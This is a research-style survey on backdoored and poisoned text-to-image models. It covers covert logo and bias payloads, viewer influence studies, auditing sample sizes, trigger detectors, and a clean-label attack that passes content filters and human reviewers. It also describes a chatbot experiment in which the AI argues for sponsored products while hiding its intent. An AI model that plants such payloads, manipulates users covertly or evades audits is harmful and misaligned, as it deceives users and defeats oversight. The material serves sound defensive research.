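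Under the first attack, the defense reduced the share of edited images containing the logo from about half to 12.6%. Some of the remaining logos were probably Apple logos that the editor would have drawn anyway. The repainting hardly changed how well images matched their prompts, though someone who wanted a perfectly flat background for a product photo might object. It would make most sense for the editing service to run this step, because users have no reason to suspect a picture that looks fine.

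### Whom the user would blame

In each of these attacks, a user who becomes suspicious is likely to suspect the wrong party:

| Attack | What the user sees | Likely suspect | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGM, with a paid provider | A famous brand on the product they asked for | The training data | The provider |
| Silent Branding | The same logo in unrelated pictures | Whoever trained the model, perhaps the user | Whoever published the dataset |
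| Hidden shape | A normal picture, then a branded object after editing | The editing service | The service or model that made the first picture |

The provider in the burger scenario has the best excuse, because clean models also draw famous brands. It can say so to anyone who complains about a Starbucks cup, and only the provider has a version without the backdoor for comparison. The payment might be easier to prove than the tampering, and concealing the payment would probably break advertising disclosure rules.

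Silent Branding leaves its victims more evidence if they look at many pictures, because an unfamiliar logo that appears on a backpack, a boat and a clock tower is hard to explain as an ordinary bias. People who fine-tuned the model themselves can retrain without the suspicious dataset and see whether the logo disappears, but someone who only downloaded the finished model can't. Even the trainer may not be able to trace the logo if it came from generated images that another person collected.

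The hidden shape is the most confusing case, because the editing service did draw the logo. The user could look for the cause by requesting the same edit on a different starting picture. If cars come out as Mercedes only with pictures from one source, that source is the cause. The test needs several attempts, since even a relevant edit reveals the logo only about half the time. Turning up the contrast of the starting picture should be quicker, because a difference of 2 on a flat background would then be visible.

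The company that owns the logo will probably come under suspicion too, though it may have had nothing to do with the attack. Companies care where their products appear. Apple reportedly doesn't let villains use its products on screen, and Malarz and colleagues showed that generators will readily draw a burning Tesla or a hacker with Apple equipment. A competitor could plant a logo to embarrass its owner, so the brand in the picture is a lead but doesn't prove who paid to put it there.

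## What viewers notice and whether it influences them

Papers about backdoored image generators often claim that the model produces the payload, that viewers don't notice it, and that it changes what they think, feel or buy. Attack researchers have tested the first claim thoroughly. Most of the evidence for the other two comes from psychology and advertising research that doesn't involve backdoors.

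Whether viewers notice a payload is independent of whether it influences them. Someone can notice that Einstein is wearing a top hat and think no differently about him. Someone can also notice that every doctor in a set of pictures is a man and still come away thinking that most doctors are men.

### Noticing a pattern in pictures of people

In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether ordinary people notice racial patterns in a set of pictures. In three online experiments, a total of 769 people saw training pictures for a prototype program that recognizes facial expressions. In some versions the happy faces were white and the sad ones Black, and in others every face was white. The researchers then asked participants whether the program treated all racial groups equally.

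Most participants in all three experiments noticed no bias, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. In the third experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants, the Black participants were more likely to see a problem, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. A company whose testers all belong to one group could therefore miss a payload that demeans another group.

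These results are encouraging for an attacker, since the participants saw a whole set of pictures and a user may see only one. But the participants were asked about the program's fairness, and someone could notice that all the sad faces were Black without realizing that this would make the program unfair. The experiments therefore don't show whether participants missed the pattern or saw it and missed its importance.

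Participants noticed bias more readily when the program made mistakes, such as misreading Black people's expressions. Users might judge an image generator's pictures more critically than training data, because the pictures are its output. But a picture of a dark-skinned doctor isn't an error, and Naseh and colleagues' stealth argument depends on their payloads containing no mistake for viewers to notice.

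In a 597-person experiment reported in *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), signs of racial diversity in the training data or among its labelers were associated with higher expectations of fairness and more trust. A dishonest supplier could therefore reduce suspicion by showing customers a few diverse examples, whatever the rest of the data contained.

### Noticing an advertisement

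Many people miss ads even when they are labeled. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans tested this with native advertising, paid articles that look like ordinary news. In their first experiment, only 17 of 242 people (7%) identified the article as advertising, according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*. In a second experiment, which tracked eye movements, 17% identified it.

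People were seven times more likely to recognize the ad when the label said "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it used vaguer phrases such as "brand voice". That ratio is very rough because there were only 17 correct answers in the whole experiment. In the eye-tracking experiment, 90% of people looked at a label in the middle of the page but only 40% looked at one at the top. Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* describes a later experiment in which explicit wording in a prominent format also improved recognition.

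Wojdynski and Evans found that people who recognized an ad as advertising generally judged it more negatively, so advertisers have a reason to disguise their ads. A covert logo in a generated picture has no label identifying it as advertising.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked brands into its answers. They gave 179 people a version with no ads, unlabeled ads or labeled ads. Between 67% and 88% of people in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. "I did notice coursera and linkedIn but never felt it was sponsored," one participant wrote. About half of the people shown a "Sponsored" label missed it.

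When the chatbot used the stronger of two language models, people rated its answers as more credible and helpful if they contained unlabeled ads than if they contained none. Some people mistook the advertisers' links for sources. The groups had only about 30 people each, and the chatbot advertised in every answer where the product was at all relevant. A service that advertised less often would probably be harder to catch.

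Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured noticing and influence in the same people. They asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. The system randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so people would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time by chance. The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were, with zero for anyone who reported no bias:

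| How the system promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page lists them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argues for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argues for them, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argues for them and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Almost nobody detected the silent placement, but it barely changed what people chose. A logo in a picture, such as one on a Starbucks cup, is more like silent placement than argument because it includes no reasons to buy the product. An attacker who shows that viewers overlook a logo therefore hasn't shown that it increases sales.

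The chatbot's arguments influenced people who noticed no bias. When it argued for the sponsored books without orders to hide its intent, people chose them 41 percentage points more often than chance, but only 22.3% of people reported any bias. Even if the chatbot swayed all of them, people who reported no bias must account for at least 19 points of the increase.

Knowing about the promotion didn't protect people much either. The labels and warning lowered the rate by 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment covered one kind of product in a single session, and a chatbot can tailor its argument to the customer, which a picture can't do.

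### Whether a familiar brand becomes a liked one

An overlooked logo might still help an advertiser through the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like what they have seen before. Robert Zajonc named the effect in 1968, and psychologists have since found it with drawings, photographs, music and nonsense words.

More exposure isn't always better. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking tends to rise and then fall. A simple formula for this shape is

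$$L(n)=a+bn-cn^2$$

where $L$ is how much a person likes something after $n$ exposures, $a$ is their liking at the start, and $b$ and $c$ are positive numbers. Liking peaks at $n=b/2c$ and then declines. An advertiser that put its logo in nearly every picture could pass the peak.

The Psychologist reported on a team that tested for the effect using people's faces and didn't find it. The researchers suggested that participants may be reluctant to say they like or dislike someone based on a face alone. So it's unclear whether repeated pictures of a politician would make people like that politician more.

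The closest evidence on silent logos comes from *The power of strangers* (Ferraro, Bettman and Chartrand, 2009), which reports four studies of what happens when people see strangers with a brand. In the experiments described in *Subconscious encounters* (2008), participants looked at photographs of ordinary people, some with a bottle of Dasani water nearby, and later chose among four brands of water. Repeated exposure made people more likely to choose Dasani, even if they were unaware of having seen it. Ferraro and colleagues attribute this to perceptual fluency, meaning that the mind processes familiar things more easily.

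This result supports both claims about people, since the viewers didn't notice the brand and it still affected their choice. But Dasani was an established brand, and choosing a bottle of water is a minor decision. The effect also depended on how viewers automatically reacted to the type of person they saw with the brand, so an attacker who can't control who appears with the logo might get mixed results. *Brand choice via incidental social media exposure* also reports that brands people saw in passing in a simulated social media feed affected their choices.

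Product placement in entertainment is another useful comparison, and researchers have studied it more. *The effectiveness of brand placements* (Babin, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of many studies and found that placements strongly affected whether people remembered the brand, but had only small to modest effects on their attitudes, intentions and behavior. Placements worked better when the brand was connected to the plot. By analogy, a branded cup in a picture of coffee might do more for an advertiser than the same logo on a clock tower.

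Babin and colleagues also found that prominent placements were more memorable but not significantly less persuasive, and that the same was true of disclosed placements. This conflicts somewhat with the results on native ads, where recognizing an ad made people more negative. This may be because paid articles are made to look like journalism, whereas people expect to see products in films. Either way, an advertiser may gain less from secrecy than the attack papers assume.

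Pictures can also change what people remember. Hellenthal, Howe and Knott (2016), in *It Must Be My Favorite Brand*, had 50 people choose a basket of brands and photographed each person with it. A week later, participants saw the photograph with some of the brands replaced by competitors they liked less, and many misremembered what they had chosen. An editing service that secretly swapped brands in people's own photos might have a similar effect. The effect would be weaker with generated scenes, because viewers have no memory of the scene to distort.

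### Whether slanted pictures change judgments

The best-known experiment with Stable Diffusion's own images is in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion for photos of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. The 100 participants first completed 100 trials. In each, they saw six faces of different races and genders and clicked on the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. One group then viewed the generated photos, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while a control group viewed fractals. Afterward, both groups repeated the first task.

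The group that saw the generated photos chose white men 32.4% of the time before seeing them and 38.2% after. The control group went from 28.4% to 27.3%, so the photos made a difference of about 7 percentage points. The effect size, $d$, which is the gap between the groups' average changes divided by how much people varied, was 0.46. Researchers usually call a value near 0.5 medium. A follow-up experiment gave similar results.

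The main limitation is that participants answered shortly after seeing the photos. Glickman and Sharot say further research is needed on how long the effect lasts. The researchers also told participants the photos showed financial managers, then asked them about financial managers, so some may have guessed what the experiment was about.

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) compared slanted pictures with more varied ones, which is closer to comparing a backdoored model with a clean one. In four preregistered experiments, participants looked at six generated faces and then estimated, for example, what percentage of American accountants are men. For each question, another 135 people answered without seeing any pictures.

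The slanted faces raised the estimates on every question except the one about the share of white people in certain professions. The varied faces lowered the estimates on all four questions. AlDahoul and colleagues call this a reduction in bias, although a lower estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. Telling people that the pictures came from AI made no significant difference, so such labels may do little to protect viewers.

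Participants had to describe each face before giving their estimate. For example, those who estimated how many Middle Eastern men have beards first described the facial hair of six such men. The experiment therefore measures the influence of traits that people had just paid attention to, and gives no evidence about traits they overlook.

An experiment with moving dots suggests that people can underestimate an influence even when they can see it. Glickman and Sharot had 120 people estimate how many dots were moving to the right, with help from three algorithms. Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had changed their answers by the same amount.

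Written advice can strengthen stereotypes too. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025, *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*) asked 782 people to pick character traits for strangers from their faces, first alone and then with what they believed was an AI's help. Stereotyped advice increased people's gender stereotyping. Advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed that stereotyping, though its influence was generally weaker. If pictures work the same way, a payload that agrees with an existing prejudice would influence viewers more than one that contradicts it. But advice gives people an answer, so it probably has a stronger effect than a picture.

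### What researchers have tested for each payload

No published experiment appears to have shown people a backdoored generator's images and then measured a change in their beliefs, mood or purchases. The evidence for the three claims differs a lot between payloads:

| Payload | Do models produce it? | Do viewers overlook it? | Does it change viewers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful or explicit images | Yes | Unlikely, except for memes they don't recognize | Not tested |
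| Demographic traits | Yes | Indirect evidence, from training pictures | Yes for slanted images from models without a backdoor |
| Political figures or symbols | Partly, but with no clear message for a party | Not tested, and a famous face is hard to miss | Not tested |
| Gloomy mood | Yes | In a study of 24 people, they saw the mood but didn't suspect tampering | Not tested |
| Brand logos | Yes | Yes for poisoned training pictures, but not tested for unprompted viewing of the finished images | Indirect evidence, from brands in ordinary photos |

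The indirect evidence on demographic traits may overstate how much a backdoor would influence viewers. When a prompt contained both trigger words, "doctor" and "reading", Naseh and colleagues' backdoor changed the pictures by about as much as the difference between AlDahoul and colleagues' slanted and varied sets. But most people would see far more pictures from prompts that contain "doctor" but not "reading", and the backdoor changed those much less.

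A direct test would give one group images from the backdoored model and another group images from the clean model, using the same prompts. Researchers would first measure the relevant judgment, then ask an open question about anything odd in the pictures, so that the question doesn't draw attention to the payload too early. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

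$$n\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people. An effect as large as the one in the financial-manager experiment would need about 75 people per group. The difference between backdoored and clean images is likely to be smaller than the difference between slanted photos and fractals, and with $d=0.15$ each group would need about 700.

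## What an auditor can find by sampling and inspection

An auditor can generate images and count what appears in them, or inspect the model's internals and training data. Counting takes little work when the auditor already knows the trigger and the trait to look for, but much more without that knowledge.

### Seeing a logo at least once

If a payload appears in a share $p$ of images, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ images is

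$$1-(1-p)^n$$

When every training image was poisoned, *Silent Branding Attack* put a logo in 45% of one model's images without any trigger. A sample of five images from that model would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one logo. If we count only logos that a person could recognize, the rate falls to about 38% and the chance to 91%.

An unfamiliar logo in one picture is weak evidence, so an auditor would probably want to see it twice. Generating nine images gives a 95% chance of that. When the researchers poisoned only a quarter of the training pictures, the logo appeared in 10.5% of generated images. At that rate, the auditor would need 28 images for a 95% chance of seeing the logo once and 44 for the same chance of seeing it twice.

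If $n$ images contain no logo, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$, at least for the kind of prompts the auditor used. For 300 images, that limit is about 1%.

These figures hold only if the auditor recognizes the logo as out of place and a clean model would almost never draw it. The second condition is true of an invented logo but not of Nike's.

### Telling a planted bias from an ordinary one

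For a trait that clean models also draw, the auditor has to compare rates. To tell a rate of $p_1$ in the suspect model from $p_0$ in the clean one, they need about this many images from each model:

$$n\approx\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)\big]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

The $z$ terms set how often the auditor accepts being wrong. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

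In tests by Naseh and colleagues, one backdoor raised the share of bald presidents in red ties from 12.0% to 64.6%. An auditor would need about 10 images per model to detect that increase. The backdoor for old Chinese people raised the rate from 43.9% to 68.8%, which would take about 59 images per model to detect. The formula behind these estimates is rough for samples as small as 10, and an exact test would need a few more images.

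The gap between the rates affects the sample size most, because halving it roughly quadruples the number of images needed. If an attacker raised the share of bald presidents only from 12% to 17%, the auditor would need about 775 images per model to detect the change.

This calculation makes several assumptions:

- The auditor has a clean model for comparison.
- They know which trait to count and which words trigger it.
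- Their judge, human or automatic, is about as accurate as the one behind the published rates.
- Each image is an independent sample.

The last assumption is easy to break. Images from one prompt resemble each other, so 59 images of one scene mostly measure how the model draws that scene. If the auditor makes $m$ images per prompt, the required total grows by a factor of about $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ measures how alike the images from one prompt are in the trait. With 20 images per prompt, the number Naseh and colleagues used, and $\rho=0.2$, a plausible but unmeasured value, the auditor would need about 280 images instead of 59. An auditor should therefore use many prompts and make only one or two images from each.

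Finding a suitable clean model for comparison can be a bigger problem. If the suspect model is supposed to be an exact copy of an official one, comparing the files is quicker than comparing pictures. Sampling is more useful when someone has openly fine-tuned the model, but then the original is an imperfect comparison. A model fine-tuned on photographs from the 1950s will draw fewer female professors, and an auditor can't tell from a significant difference whether anyone intended it.

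### When the auditor doesn't know the trigger

Suppose the auditor still knows the trait but not the pair of words that triggers it. Combining 1,000 nouns with 1,000 verbs and adjectives gives a million pairs. At 10 images per pair, the auditor would have to generate ten million images from the suspect model, which would take nearly four months at one image a second, and another ten million from the clean model.

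Ten images per pair isn't enough, because at the 5% level about 50,000 of the clean pairs would look suspicious by chance. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, the auditor has to divide the significance level by a million, which raises the requirement to about 48 images per pair. The auditor could reduce the total by generating two images per pair and following up only on the pairs that look odd, but the first round would still take two million images.

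Testing single words takes far fewer images than testing pairs if the backdoor leaks, meaning that one of the trigger words produces the payload on its own. For the dark-skinned doctor, the payload's average rate with only one of the two trigger words was 32.6% in the tampered model and 13.2% in the clean one. Detecting that difference takes about 70 images per word, or 140,000 for all 2,000 words. Correcting for 2,000 tests raises the total to about 456,000, roughly a hundredth of the 48 million needed to test pairs.

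How well this works depends on the backdoor. Here are the images needed per model, rounded up and without any correction for multiple tests:

| Planted trait | With both trigger words | With the first word only |
|---|---|---|
| Female professor | 7 | 15 |
| Dark-skinned doctor | 7 | 96 |
| Bald president with a red tie | 10 | 177 |
| Einstein in a top hat | 16 | 471 |
| Yellow wall behind a president | 22 | About 25,000 |
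| Old Chinese person | 59 | 330 |

An auditor testing single words would find the female professor almost immediately but would have practically no chance of finding the yellow wall, because the word "president" alone raised the rate of yellow walls by only one percentage point.

Prompts similar to the trigger can also produce the payload. *PEPPER* (2025), which proposes a defense that rewrites prompts, reports that after an attack on the phrase "latte coffee", similar phrases could produce the attacker's image. An auditor may therefore be able to narrow the search by testing one phrase from each group of similar phrases and looking more closely at any group that produces suspicious images.

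The same paper reports that some attacks, including EvilEdit, work less well in longer prompts. Naseh and colleagues' payloads also appeared more often with short prompts, so an auditor searching for a backdoor should use short prompts.

A deployer can also sample from its own users' prompts. This focuses the audit on the payloads that users are seeing, though it won't reveal a trigger that nobody types.

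### Audits that don't start with a list of traits

Some tools look for bias without needing a list of traits from the auditor. OpenBias, as Cai and colleagues describe it, gives captions to a language model, which proposes biases that might affect the pictures. A model that answers questions about images then checks the generated pictures for each one. TIBET also starts from the prompt and works out which kinds of bias might be relevant.

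With these tools, a language model writes the list instead of a person, but it still does so before it is given any pictures. For "a president writing a letter", it might well list age, gender and race, but it is much less likely to list yellow walls, because nothing in the prompt suggests them.

Cai and colleagues' results fit this explanation. OpenBias was right 46.6% of the time on planted biases of gender, race and age, but only 15.6% of the time on headwear such as bandanas and cowboy hats. It had no usable results for hairstyles, facial features or accessories.

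Their own detector does better because it identifies recurring traits from the pictures themselves. With ten images, it was right 97.1% of the time on accessories, a category that included a Nike T-shirt, and 93.3% on hairstyles. It was weakest on facial features such as mustaches and blue eyes, at 73.0%. An open-ended audit can therefore find a trait that nobody listed, provided that it includes pictures from a triggered prompt.

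Average accuracy fell from 91.6% with ten images to 78.6% with five and 68.1% with three. Small sets also risk false alarms, because the researchers generated 30 images, moved a window along them and kept the most skewed result. If a clean model draws a trait 30% of the time, there is about a 44% chance that three images in a row somewhere among the 30 will show it, which would be enough to exceed the detector's threshold. With a window of ten, this would almost never happen.

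Vice and colleagues, who built the burger backdoor, proposed general measures of a model's bias in *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023). These measures cover whatever appears across the model's images rather than one chosen trait. The researchers tested them on models they had built with known biases toward the same three brands. Some of these models needed a trigger word, while others had an "extreme" bias that could appear with any prompt.

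That makes it one of the few audit methods tested on brands and on payloads without a trigger. However, an extreme bias is easier to find, and a user would notice it too. Measures that rely on automatic captions may also miss a logo, as the captions often did in tests of the burger backdoor.

A better audit would probably compare the suspect model directly with a clean one. The auditor would show a judge unlabeled sets of pictures from each model, ask which traits differ, and then count those traits in a fresh batch. The fresh batch matters because a judge who considers hundreds of traits will find some differences by chance. GPT-4o spotted a recurring logo in a set of training pictures, which suggests that current models could identify the differing traits.

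Testing for more traits requires fewer extra images than testing more triggers, because an auditor can check the same images for every trait. In the million-pair search, checking for 100 traits instead of one would increase the number of images needed per pair from 48 to 61.

### Detectors that look for triggered prompts

Other tools classify individual prompts as triggered or clean. A deployer can run them on live traffic, and an auditor can run them on a record of past prompts. They can find a backdoor only if one of those prompts contains the trigger.

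T2IShield (2024) examines the cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each region of the image responds to each token. A trigger tends to dominate the other tokens' maps, making them all look alike. UFID compares images generated from variations of a prompt and needs no access to the model's internals. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (Zhai, 2025) proposes NaviT2I, a detector that hides one token at a time and measures how much the denoiser's early activity changes. A token with an unusually large effect may be a trigger.

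Triggers have since become more natural, and three detectors from 2026 look for less obvious signals.

#### Scaling the cross-attention

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, deliberately disturb the model and measure its response. Their detector, SET, multiplies the cross-attention scores by a factor $\lambda$:

$$R^{\lambda}=\text{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

$S$ holds the scores between image regions and tokens, and $V$ holds what each token contributes. The softmax turns each region's scores into shares that sum to 1. A $\lambda$ above 1 gives more weight to the tokens with the highest scores, and a $\lambda$ below 1 evens out the shares. SET measures how far $R^\lambda$ moves from the normal response $R^1$ over the first five denoising steps, using five values of $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 20. It learns the usual pattern from 1,000 clean prompts and flags any prompt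 that falls too far from it.

The paper includes a theorem about why this should work. Near $\lambda=1$, the average squared shift is about $\Gamma(\lambda-1)^2$, so the averages for clean and triggered prompts will separate if $\Gamma$ differs between them. But the theorem assumes this difference, which is the main thing one would want to prove. It also applies only close to $\lambda=1$, whereas SET uses factors far from 1. The evidence that the method works therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

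SET is good at ranking prompts by how suspicious they are but sometimes bad at choosing the cutoff for flagging them. On IBA, an attack that uses sentence structure as its trigger, SET's AUROC (the chance that a random triggered prompt gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one) was 92.9%. Its accuracy was only 64.9%, when guessing would give 50%.

SET is also sensitive to its settings. Its average AUROC was 95.1% with 1,000 clean prompts but 44.5%, which is worse than chance, with 1,200. More clean data shouldn't make detection worse, so the chosen settings may suit these attacks and not others. A deployer facing an unknown attack couldn't tune the detector in the same way.

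#### Noise consistency over time

*Backdoor Sentinel* compares the denoiser's noise estimates at neighboring steps:

$$\text{TNC}_t=\text{MSE}(\hat\epsilon_t,\hat\epsilon_{t-1})$$

The mean squared difference (MSE) follows a fairly stable pattern with a clean prompt, but a trigger can make it spike as the image shifts toward the payload. The detector, TNC-Detect, calculates the average and spread of the MSE at each step from 500 clean prompts. It flags a prompt if the value at any step is above the average by more than a set number of standard deviations, which varies between 2.5 and 6.

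The auditor needs only a record of the noise estimates, not the model's weights, which would help with companies that keep their weights secret. But the paper assumes that the company is the victim of somebody else's backdoor. A company that planted the payload itself could send false records. The researchers suggest processing the records in secure hardware to protect the company's secrets, but this wouldn't by itself prove that the records came from the model the public uses.

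#### Normal diffusion dynamics

Li and colleagues, a different team whose paper also described the backdoored add-on MasqLoRA, built a detector called NDDL. It uses a small model trained to predict how a clean generation develops. The model takes a summary of the cross-attention, the partly finished image and the noise estimate at one step, and predicts the same summary at the next step. NDDL flags the prompt if the prediction errors are unusually large over any short stretch of steps.

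They show that the error for a triggered prompt satisfies

$$\text{error}\ge\lVert\delta_t\rVert-\eta_t$$

where $\delta_t$ is the backdoor's push at step $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the largest error that the predictor makes on normal steps. The bound gives a guarantee only for large pushes. If the push is less than twice $\eta_t$, the error could be no larger than that of a clean prompt. A payload that slightly changes someone's age or expression might well push the generation less than one that replaces a cat with a bird.

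#### How accurate the detectors are

These are the main results, all on early versions of Stable Diffusion and with equal or nearly equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts:

| Detector | Access needed | Attacks tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SET | Weights and internal activity | Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion, BadT2I, EvilEdit, IBA | 64.9% to 99.3%, average 84.8% |
| TNC-Detect | Noise records | BadT2I with two kinds of trigger, VillanDiffusion, EvilEdit, Personalization | 74.4% to 96.2%, average 86.1% |
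| NDDL | Weights and internal activity | BadT2I, EvilEdit, MasqLoRA, Rickrolling, STEBA | 96.8% to 99.0%, average 98.1% |

VillanDiffusion is a 2023 attack on the denoiser. *STEDiff* (Pan, 2026) presents STEBA, a faster way to plant a backdoor, and a detector with a detection rate of up to 99.8%. NDDL was between 89.3% and 99.3% accurate in its developers' tests. They also tested it on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where it was 91.2% accurate against the Rickrolling attack.

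NDDL looks like the clear winner, but the three teams disagree widely about the older detectors. All three tested EvilEdit, with these accuracies:

| Detector | SET's developers | TNC-Detect's developers | NDDL's developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | 42.4% and 49.7% (two versions) | 51.0% and 49.1% (two versions) | 85.3% |
| UFID | 51.8% | 54.2% | 62.5% |
| NaviT2I | 61.2% | 63.4% | 94.8% |
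| The team's own detector | 65.1% | 74.4% | 98.5% |

NaviT2I is close to useless in two of these comparisons and excellent in the third. NDDL's test used real users' prompts and Stable Diffusion v1.5, while the other tests mainly used photo captions and v1.4, which may explain part of the gap. NDDL's test was apparently easier for every detector, so the averages don't show that NDDL is 13 points better than SET. To establish how the detectors compare, an independent team would have to run all of them on the same prompts.

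Findings also differ on the stage of generation at which a backdoor is easiest to detect. SET worked best on the first five steps, whereas NDDL did worst in the early stage and best in the middle. *Backdoor Sentinel* reports that Personalization shows up mainly in the middle and late steps, and that NaviT2I misses it because the detector examines mostly the first. A detector that covers the whole generation process is safer against an unknown attack.

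Triggers are so rare that even NDDL would probably raise far more false alarms than real ones. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger and NDDL wrongly flagged 1.8% of clean prompts, it would raise about 180 false alarms for every real one.

A flagged prompt can still help locate the trigger or repair the model. NDDL can replace each word in turn with a bland one and check which replacement stops the prompt from being flagged. It identified the complete trigger in 98.8% of prompts with one-token triggers and 89.2% of those with whole-sentence triggers. *Backdoor Sentinel* also describes a repair that starts from one flagged prompt and doesn't require knowing the trigger. The repair reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 84.9% to 1.5%.

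#### Bias, brands and payloads without a trigger

None of the three teams tested its detector on a demographic bias, a brand or a trigger-free payload. The attacks they used mostly insert a picture, replace one object with another or change the whole scene.

Results may be worse on subtle payloads. *Backdoor Sentinel* explains that BadT2I and EvilEdit are hard to detect because they often change only part of the image, and a red tie or a logo on a shirt changes even less. But the pair of words that triggers a bias might still leave a clear trace inside the model, which would have to be tested.

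These detectors have a more basic problem with trigger-free payloads, because they learn what is normal by running clean prompts through the suspect model itself. If the model adds a logo to pictures of almost anything, the reference pictures will have logos too, and the detector will learn that logos are normal. The same goes for a gloomy slant applied to every prompt. Sampling works well on these payloads because one that appears everywhere is the easiest kind to count.

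### Semantic drift in ordinary prompts

The Rickrolling backdoor that spoiled ordinary requests for black-and-white photos left a trace that an auditor could look for without knowing the trigger. Chen and Zhu call the underlying change in the text encoder semantic drift, and measure it for a prompt $x$ as

$$\text{SDS}(x)=1-\cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),f_{\text{backdoored}}(x)\big)$$

where $f$ gives the encoder's embedding. A score of 0 means that the backdoor hasn't changed the embedding's direction.

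They compared prompts related to each backdoor's payload with unrelated prompts. None of the prompts contained the trigger. For the black-and-white payload, the related prompts combined 20 subjects, such as a cat and a bridge, with six ways of asking for a black-and-white picture. On average, these drifted 9.43 times as much as the unrelated prompts. The ratio was 3.17 for the blurry-style payload and 1.50 for the dog payload.

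This happens because the attacker's training moves triggered prompts but tries to hold ordinary ones in place. The payload's own embedding, at a point $x_0$, hardly moves, but the space around it gets distorted. For a prompt a small distance $\delta$ away, the shift is roughly

$$\Delta f(x_0+\delta)\approx\Delta f(x_0)+J\delta$$

The matrix $J$ describes how quickly the shift changes as one moves away from $x_0$. Near a backdoor's target, $J$ is unusually large, so prompts with almost the same meaning can shift by quite different amounts.

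This points an auditor to the payload instead of the trigger. The first check requires no image generation, so the auditor can quickly score thousands of prompts about different styles, objects and brands. A group of prompts that has drifted much more than the rest deserves a closer look.

The method is much less promising for objects than for styles. The dog payload caused no significant overall drop in the CLIP score. Chen and Zhu argue that it still harmed the worst-affected prompts, but their evidence is weak. At the 5% mark, the score fell by 0.026 for dog-related prompts and 0.023 for unrelated ones, and at the 1% mark the unrelated prompts did slightly worse.

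To measure drift, an auditor also needs a clean encoder for comparison. Anyone who has one could usually replace the suspect encoder with it, which would remove the backdoor without finding it. Measuring drift makes more sense when someone has fine-tuned the encoder for a legitimate reason and the deployer wants to keep the improvements.

Drift scores also depend on the type of attack. Textual inversion, which trains only the embedding of a new token, caused little damage to ordinary prompts. Chen and Zhu leave attacks on the denoiser for future work. If an attacker changes only the denoiser, every drift score is zero because the encoder is unchanged, however strong the bias or branding in the pictures.

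### Inspecting the training data

An auditor with access to the training data can avoid much of the guesswork about triggers. But the usual check, comparing pictures with their captions, won't find a planted bias like the dark-skinned doctors, because the captions are true.

Grouping the pictures by the words in their captions would work better. An automatic judge could label the visible traits in each picture once, and a program could check which traits are unusually common for each pair of words. Naseh and colleagues mixed 400 poisoned image-caption pairs into a set of up to 200,000. Inspecting all 200,000 pictures would take a lot of work, but far less than generating ten million.

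If 18% of the doctors in the rest of the data have dark skin, the chance that ten unrelated pictures of a doctor reading would all show dark skin is about 4 in 100 million. Even a search over a million word pairs should therefore find hardly any such groups by luck. But it would find many that nobody planted, because real pictures are full of patterns. The auditor would have to judge which groups look planted, perhaps by checking whether the pictures all came from one source.

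This approach works only if the payload is visible in the training pictures. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (CVPR 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need a visible payload. The paper calls it the first clean-label backdoor for text-to-image models, meaning that each poisoned picture still matches its caption. Naseh and colleagues' poisoned pictures openly showed the trait. The pictures in this attack look ordinary, but they contain faint noise that makes the model treat them as something closer to the unsafe payload.

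*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* states in its abstract that the attack evades mainstream defenses and commercial content filters. An unofficial summary of the paper indicates that the filters passed the poisoned training pictures, which look harmless. The finished model still produces visibly unsafe images, so a checker on its output would have something to detect.

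The same summary reports that three people reviewed 50 poisoned pairs mixed with 150 clean ones and accepted all 50 poisoned pairs. Similar reviewers would therefore probably catch fewer than about 6% of such pairs. This attack needs only a few dozen poisoned pictures, so a low catch rate is less likely to expose it than an attack that needs hundreds. Adding random noise to the pictures before training nearly eliminated the backdoor but left them visibly grainy.
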